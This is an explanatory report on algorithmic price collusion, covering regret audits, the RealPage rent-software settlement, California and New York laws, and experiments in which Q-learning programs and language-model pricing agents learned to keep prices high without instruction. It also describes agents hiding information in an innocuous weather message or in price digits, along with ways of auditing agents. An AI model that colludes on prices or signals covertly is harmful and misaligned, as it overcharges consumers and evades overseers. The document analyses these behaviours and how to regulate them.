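Ten days would be too few in practice. The test in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* has to pass a seller whose regret is within the limit and fail one whose regret is at least twice the limit, both at a chosen level of confidence. This requirement determines how many days of data the auditor needs. Sellers between the two levels may pass or fail. At 95% confidence, an agency that tested 1,000 sellers within the limit might still fail as many as 50 of them.

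The auditor also needs to know how much the shop would have sold at prices it did not charge. If shop A had charged £10 every day, its records would contain no direct evidence of sales at £8. The original method therefore required a seller's program to try every price occasionally and to record how likely it was to choose each one. Shop C's £20 of regret is the cost of such a trial. The idea is that any good pricing program can add enough trials to pass, though its profits will be slightly lower and data collection will take longer.

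A seller may hide or exaggerate its costs, so the auditor uses a "plausible" regret, the lowest regret consistent with what those costs might be. This favours the seller when its accounts are unclear.

In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) dropped the requirement to try every price. Their auditor calculates the highest calibrated regret that fits the recorded data, so it interprets any gaps in a seller's record in the way least favourable to the seller. They prove that this test clears at least as many sellers as any other test that reliably catches high regret.

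The audit detects sellers that hold back from competing, but it cannot show whether prices are fair or whether a market has too few sellers. A monopolist that charges the most profitable price has no regret, so it passes.

The audit can also fail a seller for conduct that the law permits. The auditor holds the rival's price fixed in the calculation, so the result doesn't account for the price-matching that gives shop A's owner a good reason to stay at £10. European courts let firms adapt to their competitors in this way. Hartline and colleagues interpret their audit as the basis for a per se rule, under which high regret would itself be the offence. Legislators would have to change the law first, and then decide what to do about sellers who fail the audit because they are incompetent or are selling off old stock.

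### High prices without threats

Tacit collusion usually depends on each seller expecting its rival to punish a price cut, but banning pricing programs that retaliate would not be enough to prevent high prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues proved that if one seller uses any program that learns to have low regret, and a second seller then chooses a profitable strategy against it, prices end up close to those of a monopoly. This can happen even if the second seller ignores the first one's prices completely.

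An invented example shows how this can happen. The poster shops can charge any whole number of pounds from £5 to £10, and competition would push the price down to £5 or £6. Each morning, Shop B picks its price at random, with a 60% chance of £10, a 20% chance of £8 and a 20% chance of £7. Shop A's program learns how much Shop A earns on average at each price it could charge.

| Shop A's price | Average daily profit |
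|---|---|
| £10 | £180 |
| £9 | £300 |
| £8 | £280 |
| £7 | £270 |
| £6 | £200 |
| £5 | £100 |

Shop A settles on £9. Customers buy from whichever shop is cheaper and pay £8.40 on average. Shop B earns £140 a day, compared with at most £100 if both shops charged £6 or less. Shop B never reacts to shop A, so it cannot be threatening anyone, and shop A is only choosing its best price. An investigator who read both programs would find nothing that looks like retaliation.

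The reply is to audit both shops. Shop A has no regret, but shop B could have earned £400 a day by charging £8 against shop A's steady £9. Shop B's regret is £260 a day, so it fails the audit. In reality, shop A would have responded to a permanent price of £8 by cutting its own, which is why shop B's strategy makes sense, but the audit doesn't take that response into account.

The reply depends on using calibrated regret. A weaker measure, best-in-hindsight regret, compares the seller's profit only with what it would have earned by charging one fixed price throughout. Hartline and colleagues show that an opponent can lead a program that meets only this weaker standard into charging high prices, and that a rule based on it would not rule out this manipulation.

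The two measures can differ for the same shop. Suppose a rival charges £10 on half the days and £6 on the rest, and the shop charges £8 when the rival charges £10 and £6 when the rival charges £6. The shop earns £250 a day on average. No fixed price would have earned more (£9 every day would also have earned £250), so its best-in-hindsight regret is zero. But charging £9 instead of £8 would have earned another £100 on each of the £8 days, which make up half the total, so its calibrated regret is £50 a day.

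The counterexample therefore defeats both a ban on threats and an audit of shop A alone, but not an audit of every seller. The regulator would still find the case hard to argue, because shop B's owner could say that she never looks at her rival's prices and likes to run random sales. Shops do run sales, and an honest one might leave the same record.

### Finding a benchmark for agents

The petrol study was possible partly because a law made every station report its prices to the same place in the same form. Auditors of AI agents mostly lack comparable records. A developer's logs cover its own agents, but if one company's agent buys from another's, each company's logs may record only its own side of the deal. The study needed reports from both stations in two-station markets, because margins rose only where both had adopted pricing algorithms.

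A shared log would need less detail than a full record of what each agent did. For a purchase, it could list the time, product, price, seller, agent's name and model version, and whether a person approved it. Recording the agent and model version would save auditors from having to guess who was using what, as the economists had to do in Germany. Privacy would be a bigger problem than with petrol prices, which stations display by the road, because a person's purchases may reveal an illness or a debt. An agency could collect the records without customers' names, or take a random sample.

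Petrol markets also have an obvious measure of harm, which is a station's margin. Economists can calculate it from the station's price and the wholesale price, and compare it with margins elsewhere. Agents do many kinds of work, so an auditor would need a different benchmark for each kind.

| Task | Possible benchmark | Records needed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying goods | The cheapest offer that met the customer's request | All the offers available at that moment | Customers care about more than the price |
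| Negotiating | Deals that people reached in similar cases | Each side's limit and the final terms | Nobody knows what a tougher opening would have achieved |
| Writing code | The share of changes that people later undo or repair | The project's history, with the agent's work marked | Serious faults may stay hidden for years |

Buying goods is closest to the petrol case. If a customer asks for a particular printer by Friday and the agent pays £129 when another reliable shop offered it for £119, the agent has cost the customer £10. An auditor could average that figure over thousands of purchases, much as Hartline, Long and Zhang average a seller's regret. This works only if the request is specific. The Trivago case showed that the cheapest offer may lack a free breakfast, and a customer who asks for "a decent printer" has not said how much quality is worth to them.

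A good result on each purchase could also hide a problem in the market. Suppose most shopping agents favour the same large retailer, and smaller retailers close. Every agent may have chosen the cheapest offer available that day, but shoppers now have fewer offers and face higher prices. An auditor would need to track which retailers the agents use as well as what they pay.

Many negotiations have no competitive price. If a seller will accept £700 for a used motorbike and the buyer will pay up to £1,000, any price in between leaves both better off. A buyer's agent that settles for £950 gets the buyer only £50 of the £300 at stake. That looks poor, but there is no single correct share in economics. Auditors could use similar deals between people as a rough standard, as long as the agents weren't handling easier cases.

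Regret is also hard to calculate for a negotiation. The auditor of a poster shop can estimate how many customers a lower price would have attracted, because the shop tried lower prices on other days. In a negotiation, a lower opening offer would have changed the reply and then the second offer, so its result is harder to estimate. An auditor could rerun the negotiation with two agents under test conditions, but that would no longer be outcome monitoring.

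For code, an auditor could count how often people undo an agent's changes. Suppose they undo 6% of the agent's changes within a month, compared with 4% of changes written by people. The agent may be worse, or its users may give it the jobs nobody wants. The petrol study's method could help separate these explanations. If some companies' head offices introduced the agent for all their teams and others did not, an auditor could compare the two groups before and after, without relying on which teams chose to use it. She would also know the exact date of adoption.

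Outcome monitoring would not catch a rare disaster. If an agent wipes a customer's files once in a million tasks, the average barely changes. Monitoring works best for small harms that happen often, and even then it can be slow. The first version of the petrol study appeared more than three years after the software spread.

Where no absolute benchmark exists, an auditor can compare agents with one another and investigate the ones that do worse. This fails if they share a fault. Two petrol stations whose margins have risen to the same high level look normal when compared. Assad, Clark and their colleagues could measure the increase only because other areas had no pricing software, or had it at only one station. If nearly every shopping agent ran on one of a few models, an auditor would have no such areas for comparison and would need records from before the agents arrived, or from customers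 who still do their own shopping.

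## The case for restricting inputs and design instead of auditing behaviour

An auditor with no unaffected market for comparison may never find out whether a shared pricing model raised prices. Supporters of design restrictions therefore want the law to limit what data a system may use, or how its makers may build it, so that a regulator can act without first proving the system's effect on prices. The American case against RealPage, which sells rent-setting software to landlords, provides a detailed example of such limits.

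### How the rent software worked

RealPage is the largest US supplier of commercial software for setting apartment rents. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the government's settlement with the company, describes how two RealPage products, AI Revenue Management and YieldStar, pulled data from the programs landlords already used to collect rent and manage leases. The data included rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers, tenants' replies to those offers, and occupancy forecasts. Landlords would not normally see any of this information about their competitors.

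RealPage trained models on many landlords' records to predict how likely someone was to apply for a flat and how likely a tenant was to renew. At "runtime", when the software calculated a price for a particular building, it combined these predictions with other inputs, including competitors' confidential data. Landlords received new recommendations every day, according to Newsday, and did not have to follow them.

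Rules called guardrails could override the models. According to the government's complaint, the software used competitors' data to calculate a lowest and a highest price. It never recommended a price below the lowest, but it could recommend one above the highest.

Suppose the floor is $1,800 and the ceiling is $2,200. If the models produce $1,750 one week and $2,250 another, their average is $2,000. The software raises the first figure to $1,800 but leaves the second above the ceiling, so it recommends $2,025 on average. The extra $25 comes from the guardrails, not from demand.

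### What the government alleged

The Justice Department and a group of states sued RealPage in August 2024, two years after an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, and added six large landlords as defendants in January 2025. The plaintiffs alleged that the landlords had agreed with RealPage to share confidential data and to use software that they knew would align their rents. Each agreement would violate section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. The government also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for this software, arguing that suppliers without similar confidential data could not compete.

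Some of the alleged conduct was old-fashioned. Competing landlords discussed pricing strategies at meetings RealPage organised, and RealPage and its clients phoned or emailed other buildings to ask about their rents.

The data-sharing claim suited the government because it had to show only that the exchange of data was likely to harm competition, not that any two landlords had agreed on a rent. Its public evidence of actual harm was weaker. ProPublica reports that, according to prosecutors, one landlord started raising rents within a week of adopting the software and had raised them by more than 25% within 11 months. Without a comparison with similar buildings that did not use the software, nobody can tell how much of that increase would have happened anyway. RealPage's lawyer said that the company's use of data had led to lower rents and fewer empty flats.

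### The terms of the settlement

RealPage settled with the Justice Department on 24 November 2025. It paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, but agreed to follow the terms while the court considered whether to approve them. The settlement is a consent decree, which a court can enforce like any other judgment.

| Subject | What the decree requires |
|---|---|
| Data at runtime | Only the building owner's own confidential data and data available to the public, with two narrow exceptions |
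| Data in training | Other confidential data only if they are at least 12 months old and do not come from a lease still in force; no rents, except renewal offers in one model |
| Geography | No variable narrower than a state in the three existing models, or narrower than the whole country in future models |
| Price limits | Recommendations may fall below the floor by the same percentage as they may exceed the ceiling, and the landlord chooses the percentage |
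| Landlords' decisions | Each landlord configures automatic acceptance for itself; RealPage may not obstruct overrides or reward acceptance |
| Contact between people | No new surveys of competitors, and no discussion of pricing strategies at RealPage's meetings |

If the landlord in the example chose a 3% limit, recommendations could range from $1,746 to $2,266. Both of the models' figures would remain unchanged, and the average would return to $2,000. The software would also have to calculate the floor and ceiling without competitors' confidential data.

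The age limit is based on the length of American leases, which most often last 12 months. Only about 7% last longer, so the decree treats any lease record at least 16 months old as inactive, without requiring anyone to check each one. A model can still learn from old leases how tenants tend to react to a rent increase, but not what nearby buildings currently charge. The limit on geography makes it harder for a model to learn how much tenants in one city will pay.

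Under one exception, if a new building has less than two years of records and its owner has no comparable building, RealPage may borrow data from another owner's building in a different metropolitan area. It may not give two owners in the same area the same borrowed data. Under the other exception, RealPage may keep using some survey data from before 30 September 2024.

The decree still requires an audit. A monitor chosen by the Justice Department will check RealPage's compliance for three years, at RealPage's expense, and the department can extend the term by up to 18 months. Officials can also interview RealPage's staff and inspect its code, pseudocode and documents about how it trains its models. The decree expires after seven years, or after four if the department decides it is no longer necessary.

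Auditors who check the software's inputs have an easier job than economists who must estimate a competitive rent. A lease record has a date, so auditors can check whether it is old enough to use. They still need a complete list of the software's data sources, because a table labelled "market trend" could contain competitors' current rents in another form.

Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against monopolies, called the decree a "sham settlement" in a quote published by Common Dreams, because landlords could still fix prices using public data. RealPage said the terms confirmed the legality of changes it had already made or planned. Hepner's objection applies more to the data limits than to the rest of the decree, because the rules on guardrails, overrides and automatic acceptance apply even if every input is public.

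### Landlords and states in 2026

By July 2026 the Justice Department had also proposed settlements with Cortland, LivCor and Greystar, three of the landlords it had sued. Greystar, the country's largest landlord, manages almost 950,000 flats. On 6 July the department proposed a settlement with Willow Bridge, another landlord it had sued, which manages more than 240,000.

Willow Bridge runs buildings for many owners and has its own pricing program. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) explains that this program may not pool confidential data from different owners, even if all of them are Willow Bridge's clients. If the company uses another supplier's program, it must either get the supplier to certify that the program meets the decree's conditions or accept a monitor.

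According to the department's summary, one of these conditions rules out any algorithm trained on data from outside Willow Bridge. Read literally, it would exclude a RealPage model trained on other landlords' year-old leases, although RealPage's decree allows such training. The certificate is useful because a landlord cannot easily check how a supplier trained its model. But it makes the regulator depend on the supplier's word, so a false certificate would need a serious penalty.

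The states have continued their own case. RealPage argued that its federal settlement had made their claims pointless, but a federal judge in North Carolina refused to dismiss them (Nguyen, *Court Sides with Attorney General Rayfield*, Oregon Department of Justice, 2 October 2026). Morrison Foerster note that the states can also proceed against three landlords. LivCor had agreed in June to pay nine states $7 million.

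In the District of Columbia's separate lawsuit, two more landlords settled in September for a total of $9.3 million, according to Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*. A judge has since cancelled the trial date of 29 March 2027.

Renters had also sued RealPage and about 50 owners and managers. A Tennessee court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). In July, the judge there ruled that five attorneys general could still seek fines and court orders, but not compensation for residents, because the renters' settlements had already covered those claims. The defendants who settled deny wrongdoing, and their payments do not establish whether the software raised rents, or by how much.

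### California and New York write general rules

A consent decree binds only the companies that sign it. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to all industries. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method that two or more people use and that relies on competitor data to influence a price or other commercial term. Morgan Lewis (2025), a law firm, quotes the definition, which covers more than software. The law bans two kinds of conduct:

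- using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade;
- using or distributing one while coercing someone else to adopt the price or term it recommends.

According to another law firm, Pillsbury, public data are not exempt, but a firm's own tool is outside the law if it does not use competitor data. The bill also makes it easier to sue, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action by the firms. A case like the Atlantic City hotel one, if brought in California, should therefore have a better chance of surviving its first stage. A companion law raised the maximum criminal fine for a company to $6 million and introduced civil penalties of up to $1 million (Alston & Bird, 2025).

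Both of AB 325's prohibitions still require evidence about people. According to a commentary published by Mondaq, the law may not ban much that California's existing competition law allowed, because it requires a conspiracy or coercion. An earlier draft, described in a California Assembly analysis, would have gone further by banning anyone from distributing a common pricing algorithm to two or more people, intending them to use it to price similar products. The final law does not define "coerce", and no enforcement action under it appears to be public.

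New York went further, but only for rents. Since 15 December 2025, its law has prohibited landlords from setting rents on the recommendation of software that performs a "coordinating function", which roughly means collecting rental data from two or more landlords, processing them and recommending rents or other lease terms. A landlord could break this law without having spoken to another landlord. The ban applies whatever type of data the landlords pool, according to CRE Daily's *Rent Pricing Lawsuit Faces New York Challenge*, so they can't avoid it by making the data public or waiting a year.

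RealPage sued before the law took effect, arguing that its recommendations are lawful advice and that banning them violates the First Amendment right to free speech. New York's attorney general replied that the law regulates anticompetitive conduct and that landlords who use such recommendations take part in a hub-and-spoke arrangement.

On 29 September 2026, Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily blocked New York's ban on landlords' use of the software. According to Devlin's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*, Caproni treated the recommendations as commercial speech, which has less protection than political speech, so the state must show a reasonable fit between the ban and its purpose. She thought RealPage would probably win on that point, but called it a "close call". New York has asked her to reconsider. According to Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked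 Software Law*, RealPage opposes the request, and the order covers only part of the law.

Courts may still need to know how a program works, as an earlier dispute over a similar ban in Berkeley, California, shows. In April 2025 a judge declined to block that ban immediately because she wanted more information about RealPage's product, as Bloomberg Law's *RealPage Unlikely to Halt City of Berkeley's AI Rent Pricing Ban* (2025) reports. The Open Markets Institute's *RealPage Claims Berkeley Ban on Algorithmic Rent-Setting Violated Its Free Speech* disputes the description of the software's recommendations as "advice". It cites Arizona's lawsuit, which estimates that landlords follow the recommendations more than 90% of the time and alleges that those who deviate too often risk losing access to the software. If a court accepted those allegations, it would have more reason to treat the recommendations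 as part of a price-fixing scheme.

### Harrington's proposal to ban certain strategies

The economist Joseph Harrington proposed a different restriction in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018). He would make certain properties of pricing algorithms unlawful in themselves, whether or not anyone had communicated or intended to collude. The main candidate for prohibition is a strategy that rewards competitors for keeping prices high and punishes them for cutting prices.

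Harrington argued that cartel law focuses on communication because a manager's strategy exists only in the manager's head. But a pricing program contains its strategy, so an examiner can look for it in the code, or give the program different price histories and record its responses.

In the poster example, where each shop can charge £10 or £8, an examiner could test shop A's program by giving it two price histories. In the first, shop B has charged £10 every day. The second is identical except that B cut its price to £8 yesterday. If A's program charges £10 after the first history and £8 after the second, it may be punishing the cut.

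The £8 response proves little by itself, because £8 is also the most profitable reply that day. The £10 response is more suspicious, because undercutting B would have earned an extra £100. The examiner would need to repeat the test with longer histories to see whether the program returns to £10 once B does. She would also have to keep costs and demand the same throughout, because changes in either might explain the program's prices.

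Harrington's ban and a ban on competitors' confidential data would catch different programs.

| What the program does | Ban on confidential data | Ban on reward and punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its price high, matches a rival's public price cut, and returns to the high price when the rival does | Allowed | Probably banned |
| Uses rivals' confidential bookings to predict demand, but ignores their prices | Banned | Probably allowed |
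| Ignores rivals and picks prices at random, with high prices most likely | Allowed | Allowed |

The last program is the one shop B used in the example of high prices without threats. Neither ban would catch it, but a regret audit of shop B would.

Harrington did not claim to have a complete list of harmful properties. To find them, he suggested that researchers simulate markets where learning algorithms sometimes reach high prices and sometimes compete. They would look for properties that appear mostly in the high-price markets, then rerun the simulations with those properties banned.

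Suppose 80 of 200 simulated markets end with high prices. Researchers find a certain way of reacting to price cuts in 72 of them, and in only 12 of the 120 competitive markets. A ban on that reaction would catch 90% of the high-price markets and 10% of the others. Researchers could then rerun the simulation with the ban in place. If 70 of the 200 markets still reached high prices, the algorithms would have found another way to do so and the ban would have achieved little. Even if the ban worked in the simulation, the simulation might not resemble a real market, where customers, costs and competitors change.

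### Useful tools and public prices

Both kinds of ban can stop firms from doing useful things. Market data can help a new landlord fill a building, and a shop that matches a competitor's lower price gives its customers a better deal that day. The RealPage decree reduces this problem by allowing old data and making an exception for new buildings. Harrington's approach could allow price-matching unless the program also kept prices high in the way the examiner found in shop A.

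Data limits may still favour large firms. A landlord with 100,000 flats can train a model on its own records, but a landlord with 50 flats cannot. If small landlords lose access to shared data, they may price less accurately or sell to larger competitors. The decree reduces this problem by allowing the use of old data. Legislators could make it worse if they applied the stricter training rule for Willow Bridge to everyone.

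Systems that learn from public prices are a more serious problem for limits on confidential data. Pricing programs at German petrol stations could watch competitors' published prices without exchanging any data privately. In experiments, agents have also reached high prices when they could see only public prices. A ban on pooling confidential data would have made no difference in either case.

New York and California did not exempt public data, which formally closes this gap. But banning any use of public prices would prevent shops from responding to competition. California avoids this by also requiring proof of an agreement or coercion, which is the kind of evidence that design restrictions were meant to replace. Harrington's approach is more promising for programs that each learn on their own from public prices, because it tests how they use the information. But it is also a behavioural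 test, so it has the same difficulties as other tests.

### Limits for general-purpose agents

The decree's distinction between training and runtime also works for AI agents. At runtime, the main concern is shared memory. If one developer supplies agents to two competing hotels, it can keep each hotel's information in a separate database and give each agent access only to its own client's. An auditor can check the access settings, then put a false but harmless fact in one hotel's database and see whether the other hotel's agent ever uses it.

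Training is harder to restrict. A condition like Willow Bridge's, which excludes outsiders' data, would rule out general-purpose models, because nearly all their training data come from outsiders. A developer could instead exclude clients' confidential records, or train on them only once they are old enough to be harmless. The right delay would depend on the industry. The 12-month rule for rents reflects the length of a lease. A hotel's bookings may lose their value within weeks, while a drug company's research plans may stay sensitive for years.

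Limits on communication could also help. A company could prevent its pricing agent from contacting competitors' agents, or allow only forms with fixed fields such as price, quantity and delivery date. This would have blocked the harmless-looking message about the weather that agents used to hide information. But an agent can also send signals through prices. If it can choose any number of pence from 0 to 99, the pence can carry one of 100 signals. Requiring prices in whole pounds would remove those signals, but the agent could still signal with the pounds.

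Tool limits are most useful in combination. An agent that can read confidential files but cannot send anything outside the company is unlikely to leak them, and a second agent without access to the files could contact suppliers. However, someone then has to decide what to pass between the two agents, and an agent that negotiates a contract may need to both read the files and contact suppliers.

Suppliers can also influence many clients at once by giving their agents the same instructions. If a supplier sets every hotel's agent to avoid price wars by default, the hotels may price alike without sharing any data. A rule like RealPage's on automatic acceptance would require each hotel to choose its own instructions and limits, but the hotels might all accept the default anyway.

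These restrictions mostly address coordination and leaks. They would not stop agents from learning to keep prices high by watching public prices, and they would do little about a fault the underlying model acquired in training. They also would not prevent an agent from misusing access it needs for its work. An agent that negotiates with suppliers must be able to write to them, so it can also lie to them, and an agent that tidies a customer's files can delete the wrong ones.

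## Experiments in which agents learned to keep prices high

Supporters of the five views disagree about whether a system can learn harmful behaviour that nobody asked for, and whether an examiner would recognise it. The German petrol study could not settle either question because the economists never saw the stations' software. In a laboratory, researchers can inspect both the market and the programs because they build them.

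### How two programs learned to overcharge

In the best-known experiment, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two pricing programs in a simulated market and let them compete. Each program sold one product, which cost 1 per unit to make. The products were similar but not identical, so a seller that raised its price lost only some of its customers. To work out sales, the researchers gave each product a weight

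*w* = exp((*a* − *p*) ÷ *μ*)

where *p* is the price, *a* = 2 measures quality and *μ* = 0.25 measures how different the products are. A seller's share of potential customers is its own weight divided by the sum of both weights plus 1. The 1 stands for customers who buy nothing. Economists call this logit demand. If both sellers charge 1.47, each gets 47% of the customers and makes 0.47 on each sale, a profit of about 0.22.

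The table shows the profits that den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) calculated for two prices in *Artificial Collusion*, their critique of the experiment.

| Prices | Profit of seller 1 | Profit of seller 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Seller 1 charges 1.47, seller 2 charges 1.93 | 0.368 | 0.118 |
| Both charge 1.93 | 0.338 | 0.338 |

The sellers are in much the same position as the poster shops. Together they earn the most when both charge 1.93, the price a single owner of both products would charge, but in any one period either would earn more by undercutting the other. The competitive price is 1.47, because at that price neither seller can gain by changing its price alone.

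Each program could choose from 15 prices, ranging from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. It had no information about customers or costs, and received only its own profit and the two prices from the previous period. It could not send messages and was not instructed to cooperate.

The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table that estimates how much each price is worth in each situation, counting future profits as well as today's. With 15 × 15 possible pairs of previous prices and 15 prices to choose from, the table had 3,375 entries. After each period the program updated one of them:

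new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit + *δ* × best estimate in the new situation)

The learning rate *α* sets how much the latest result counts. The discount factor *δ* sets how much a profit in the next period is worth compared with the same profit now. In the main version of the experiment, *α* was 0.15 and *δ* was 0.95.

Suppose poster shop A uses this rule. It estimates that charging £10, after a day when both shops charged £10, is worth £5,000. It charges £10 and earns £300, and the best estimate for the situation it then faces is £5,400. The new estimate is

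0.85 × £5,000 + 0.15 × (£300 + 0.95 × £5,400) = £5,064.50

so £10 now looks slightly better than before.

At first the programs picked prices at random, then gradually switched to the price with the best estimate. With the main settings, a program still chose at random 67% of the time after 100,000 periods, but only 2% after a million. The researchers ended a run when neither program had changed its preferred price in any situation for 100,000 periods. They repeated each version of the experiment 1,000 times.

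### The profit-gain index

To compare results across markets, Calvano and colleagues placed the sellers' profit on a scale between competition and monopoly:

*Δ* = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0% when sellers earn only what they would under competition (0.2229 each) and 100% when they earn as much as a perfect cartel would (0.3375 each). If they earn 0.32 each on average, the index is (0.32 − 0.2229) ÷ (0.3375 − 0.2229), or 85%.

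The programs scored 85% with the main settings. When the researchers varied how fast the programs learned and how much they experimented, the score stayed between 70% and 90%. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four, which is still a large gain. It also fell below 60% when a seller entered and left the market at random.

A high score does not prove collusion, because programs that had failed to learn might also charge too much. Calvano and colleagues therefore checked whether their programs could learn to compete. When they lowered *δ* to 0.35, so that losses from a future price war hardly counted, the score dropped to 16%. The programs could choose only from a list of prices, and rounding the competitive price up to the next one on the list would by itself have produced a score of 12%. Programs without a memory of past prices also came close to competing. High prices seemed to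 depend on the programs both remembering price cuts and giving enough weight to future profits.

### The forced price cut

The researchers then tested why neither program undercut the other. They let a pair settle on its usual prices, then overrode one program for a single period, making it charge the price that would earn it the most in that period. Afterward, they returned control to the program and watched both prices.

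When one program was forced to cut its price, the other cut its own in the next period. If both had been charging 1.78, for example, the second program dropped to about 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. In most cases, both prices climbed back to their old level within five to seven periods. More than 95% of the time, the program forced to cut first earned less than if it had kept its old price. The usual loss was 3–4% of its discounted profits.

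Forcing a price cut is an audit method as well as an economic experiment. A record of the two sellers' prices would show only that they were high and steady, which expensive raw materials could also explain. Reading the code would reveal the update rule, but not what the programs had learned to do. The forced cut shows how each program would respond to a price cut after such cuts had stopped occurring, and an examiner can use it without understanding how the program works.

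Calvano and colleagues suggest that agencies could demand suspected firms' pricing algorithms and test them in a simulation of the industry. Investigators cannot rerun a market this way when human managers set the prices.

### Does the experiment resemble a real market?

den Boer and colleagues argued that the experiment gave competition agencies no reason for alarm. One objection was time. Learning took between about 400,000 and several million periods. German petrol stations change their prices about once an hour, as *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) notes, and at that pace a million periods would last 114 years.

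The delay also conflicts with the programs' goal of maximising discounted profit. With a discount factor of 0.95, everything a seller earns after period 165 adds less than 0.1% to the total. The programs were therefore still pricing almost entirely at random during the periods that determined nearly all of that total. A discount factor closer to 1 would give later profits more weight, and would suit a firm that changes prices every hour. But when den Boer and colleagues tried this in a simpler version with only two prices, the share of runs that ended in genuine collusion fell towards zero.

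They also pointed out that most of the 15 prices were above the competitive price. Two sellers who picked prices from this list at random would earn 0.28 each, which gives an index of 50% without any learning. The index should therefore be read with caution, particularly early in a run. Random pricing does not explain the final 85%, because by then the programs had almost stopped experimenting, and the short-sighted programs scored only 16% with the same list.

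Another objection was that a sensible firm would choose better software than Q-learning. When Exp3, a well-known alternative, competed against Q-learning and both sellers put heavy weight on profits far in the future, Exp3 scored 62% on a similar index and Q-learning only 26%. Two Q-learning programs scored 49% against each other. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review of the research, also found little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices.

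Calvano and colleagues acknowledged that learning took a long time, but noted that profits started to rise long before it ended and that firms could train their programs in a simulation before using them. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* later answered the objection more directly by testing more advanced algorithms in the same market. Some pairs learned to collude much faster, though only in a subset of runs. In those runs, each program was also making the best possible reply to the other.

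### Punishment or reflex

Critics have also questioned whether the reaction to the forced cut was a punishment. Den Boer and colleagues constructed a pair of strategies that passes the test without stable collusion. Both sellers normally charge 1.93, and both charge 1.47 only after seller 1 has undercut seller 2.

If an examiner forces seller 1 to cut its price, both sellers charge 1.47 in the next period and then return to 1.93. Seller 1 earns 0.59 over the two periods instead of 0.68, so seller 2 seems to have punished the cut. But seller 1 never reacts when seller 2 undercuts it, so seller 2 could charge 1.47 every period and earn 0.368 each time instead of 0.338. An examiner who forced a cut on each seller would have noticed this.

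Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that a price war also followed when one program raised its price. A cartel member would have no reason to retaliate in that case, because the rival isn't undercutting it. Some pairs of programs even settled on outcomes worse for the sellers than competition, and penalised departures from those too.

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) combined several such tests. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same kind of market, then stopped the learning and examined every pair. Their index was like the one above but measured prices instead of profits.

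| Test | What the examiner does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forced cut | Lowers one program's price for one period | The other cut its price in 1,013 of 1,024 pairs |
| Forced rise | Raises one program's price for one period | The other cut its price in 960 of 1,024 pairs |
| Punishing rival | Replaces one program with a rule that charges a high price until someone undercuts it, and the competitive price ever after | 77% of programs undercut it within four periods |
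| New partner | Matches programs from different pairs | The price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13 |
| Best plan | Calculates the most profitable way to exploit the other program | Average gain of 17.5% |

In nine out of ten pairs, the two programs returned to the same prices, or the same short cycle of prices, from every possible starting point, no matter who had disturbed the prices or how. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the programs had no rule for deterring price cuts. Each pair had learned a way of pricing that worked only between those two programs.

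Calvano and colleagues had already seen part of this. When they gave their programs new partners, the profit index fell from 85% to about 20%, though the new pairs learned to charge high prices again in less than a tenth of the original time. They also argued against a mere reflex. After a small forced cut, both prices fell further before they recovered, whereas prices that were simply drifting back to their resting point should have started rising at once. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) also supports them, finding that Q-learning programs again learned to punish price cuts in a market simple enough for their strategies to be interpreted.

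The two sides are partly measuring different things. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed that a single forced price cut loses money in 92% of pairs, so the threat of retaliation does discourage simple price cuts. The 17.5% gain they found comes from a longer plan that accounts for the other program's reactions. Neither program ever tries such a plan, because both have stopped experimenting.

The remedy may depend on which explanation is right. Harrington's ban on strategies that reward and punish would help only if those strategies keep prices up. If the cause is too little experimenting, a regulator could require pricing programs to keep trying other prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* cites simulations in which Q-learning programs that experimented enough did not collude.

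Checking a program's inputs cannot replace these tests. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) showed that programs can learn to sustain high prices without using the rival's past prices. A program punishes itself for cutting its price by keeping it unprofitably low for a while, which makes cutting unattractive. An auditor who saw that a program received no data about competitors might therefore wrongly clear it.

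### Pricing agents that need no training

Language models avoid the problem of slow learning. They have already learned from broad data, so a firm can use one without expensive training for its own market (*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, 2026). In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) replaced the Q-learning programs in Calvano's market with agents built on language models.

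Each agent received instructions in everyday language to maximise its firm's long-term profit. It saw every price from earlier periods and its own sales, but not the formula that determined those sales. The instructions did not mention cooperating, retaliating or avoiding price wars, or say that the competitor was also a machine. The agents could influence each other only through their prices.

Pairs of agents quickly and consistently settled on prices well above the competitive level. The size of the gap depended on a few lines in the instructions. One version repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, and another mentioned that a lower price could sell more units. Both led to high prices, but the agents came close to earning monopoly profits with the first version.

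The first version would seem harmless even to a lawyer looking for collusion. Its effect would show up only in a test that compared the two versions.

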